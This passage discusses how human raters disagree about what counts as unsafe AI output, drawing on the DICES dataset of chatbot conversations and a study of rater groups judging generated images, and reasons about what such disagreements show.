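Somebody also has to decide which answers count as unsafe, and people often disagree. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presented safety ratings from a large and varied group of people, partly because earlier work had neglected differences between populations. In the larger part of the dataset, as described in *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India answered questions about a chatbot's last reply in 990 conversations where people had tried to provoke it. Each question received about 72 answers, enough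 to compare groups instead of just recording the majority view.

A later study of computer-generated pictures, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), found that safety ratings differed by the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. A varied group of raters also called some pictures unsafe because they reflected social biases, while experts rated the same pictures safe. The experts rated some violent pictures unsafe that the varied group rated safe.

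This pattern rules out the explanation that both groups ranked the pictures in the same order and one was merely stricter. The stricter group would then have flagged everything the other group flagged, and more. Unless the differences over violence were due to chance, the groups must have noticed different things or given different weight to the same things. People who share a concept can still differ in both ways. For example, a rater who has often met a particular stereotype may see it at once in a picture that looks ordinary to an expert.

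The wording of the question matters too. The DICES raters had to consider "all potential safety issues", and the question listed bias and misinformation among them. A rater who would not normally call a stereotype unsafe might have answered "yes" because bias was on the list. Ratings collected this way show how people apply a given list of safety issues, but not whether they would have chosen the same issues themselves.

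Researchers could learn more by pointing out the stereotype to an expert who had called the picture safe. If she changed her rating, she had probably overlooked it; otherwise, she might have a narrower concept of safety than the rater who flagged it.
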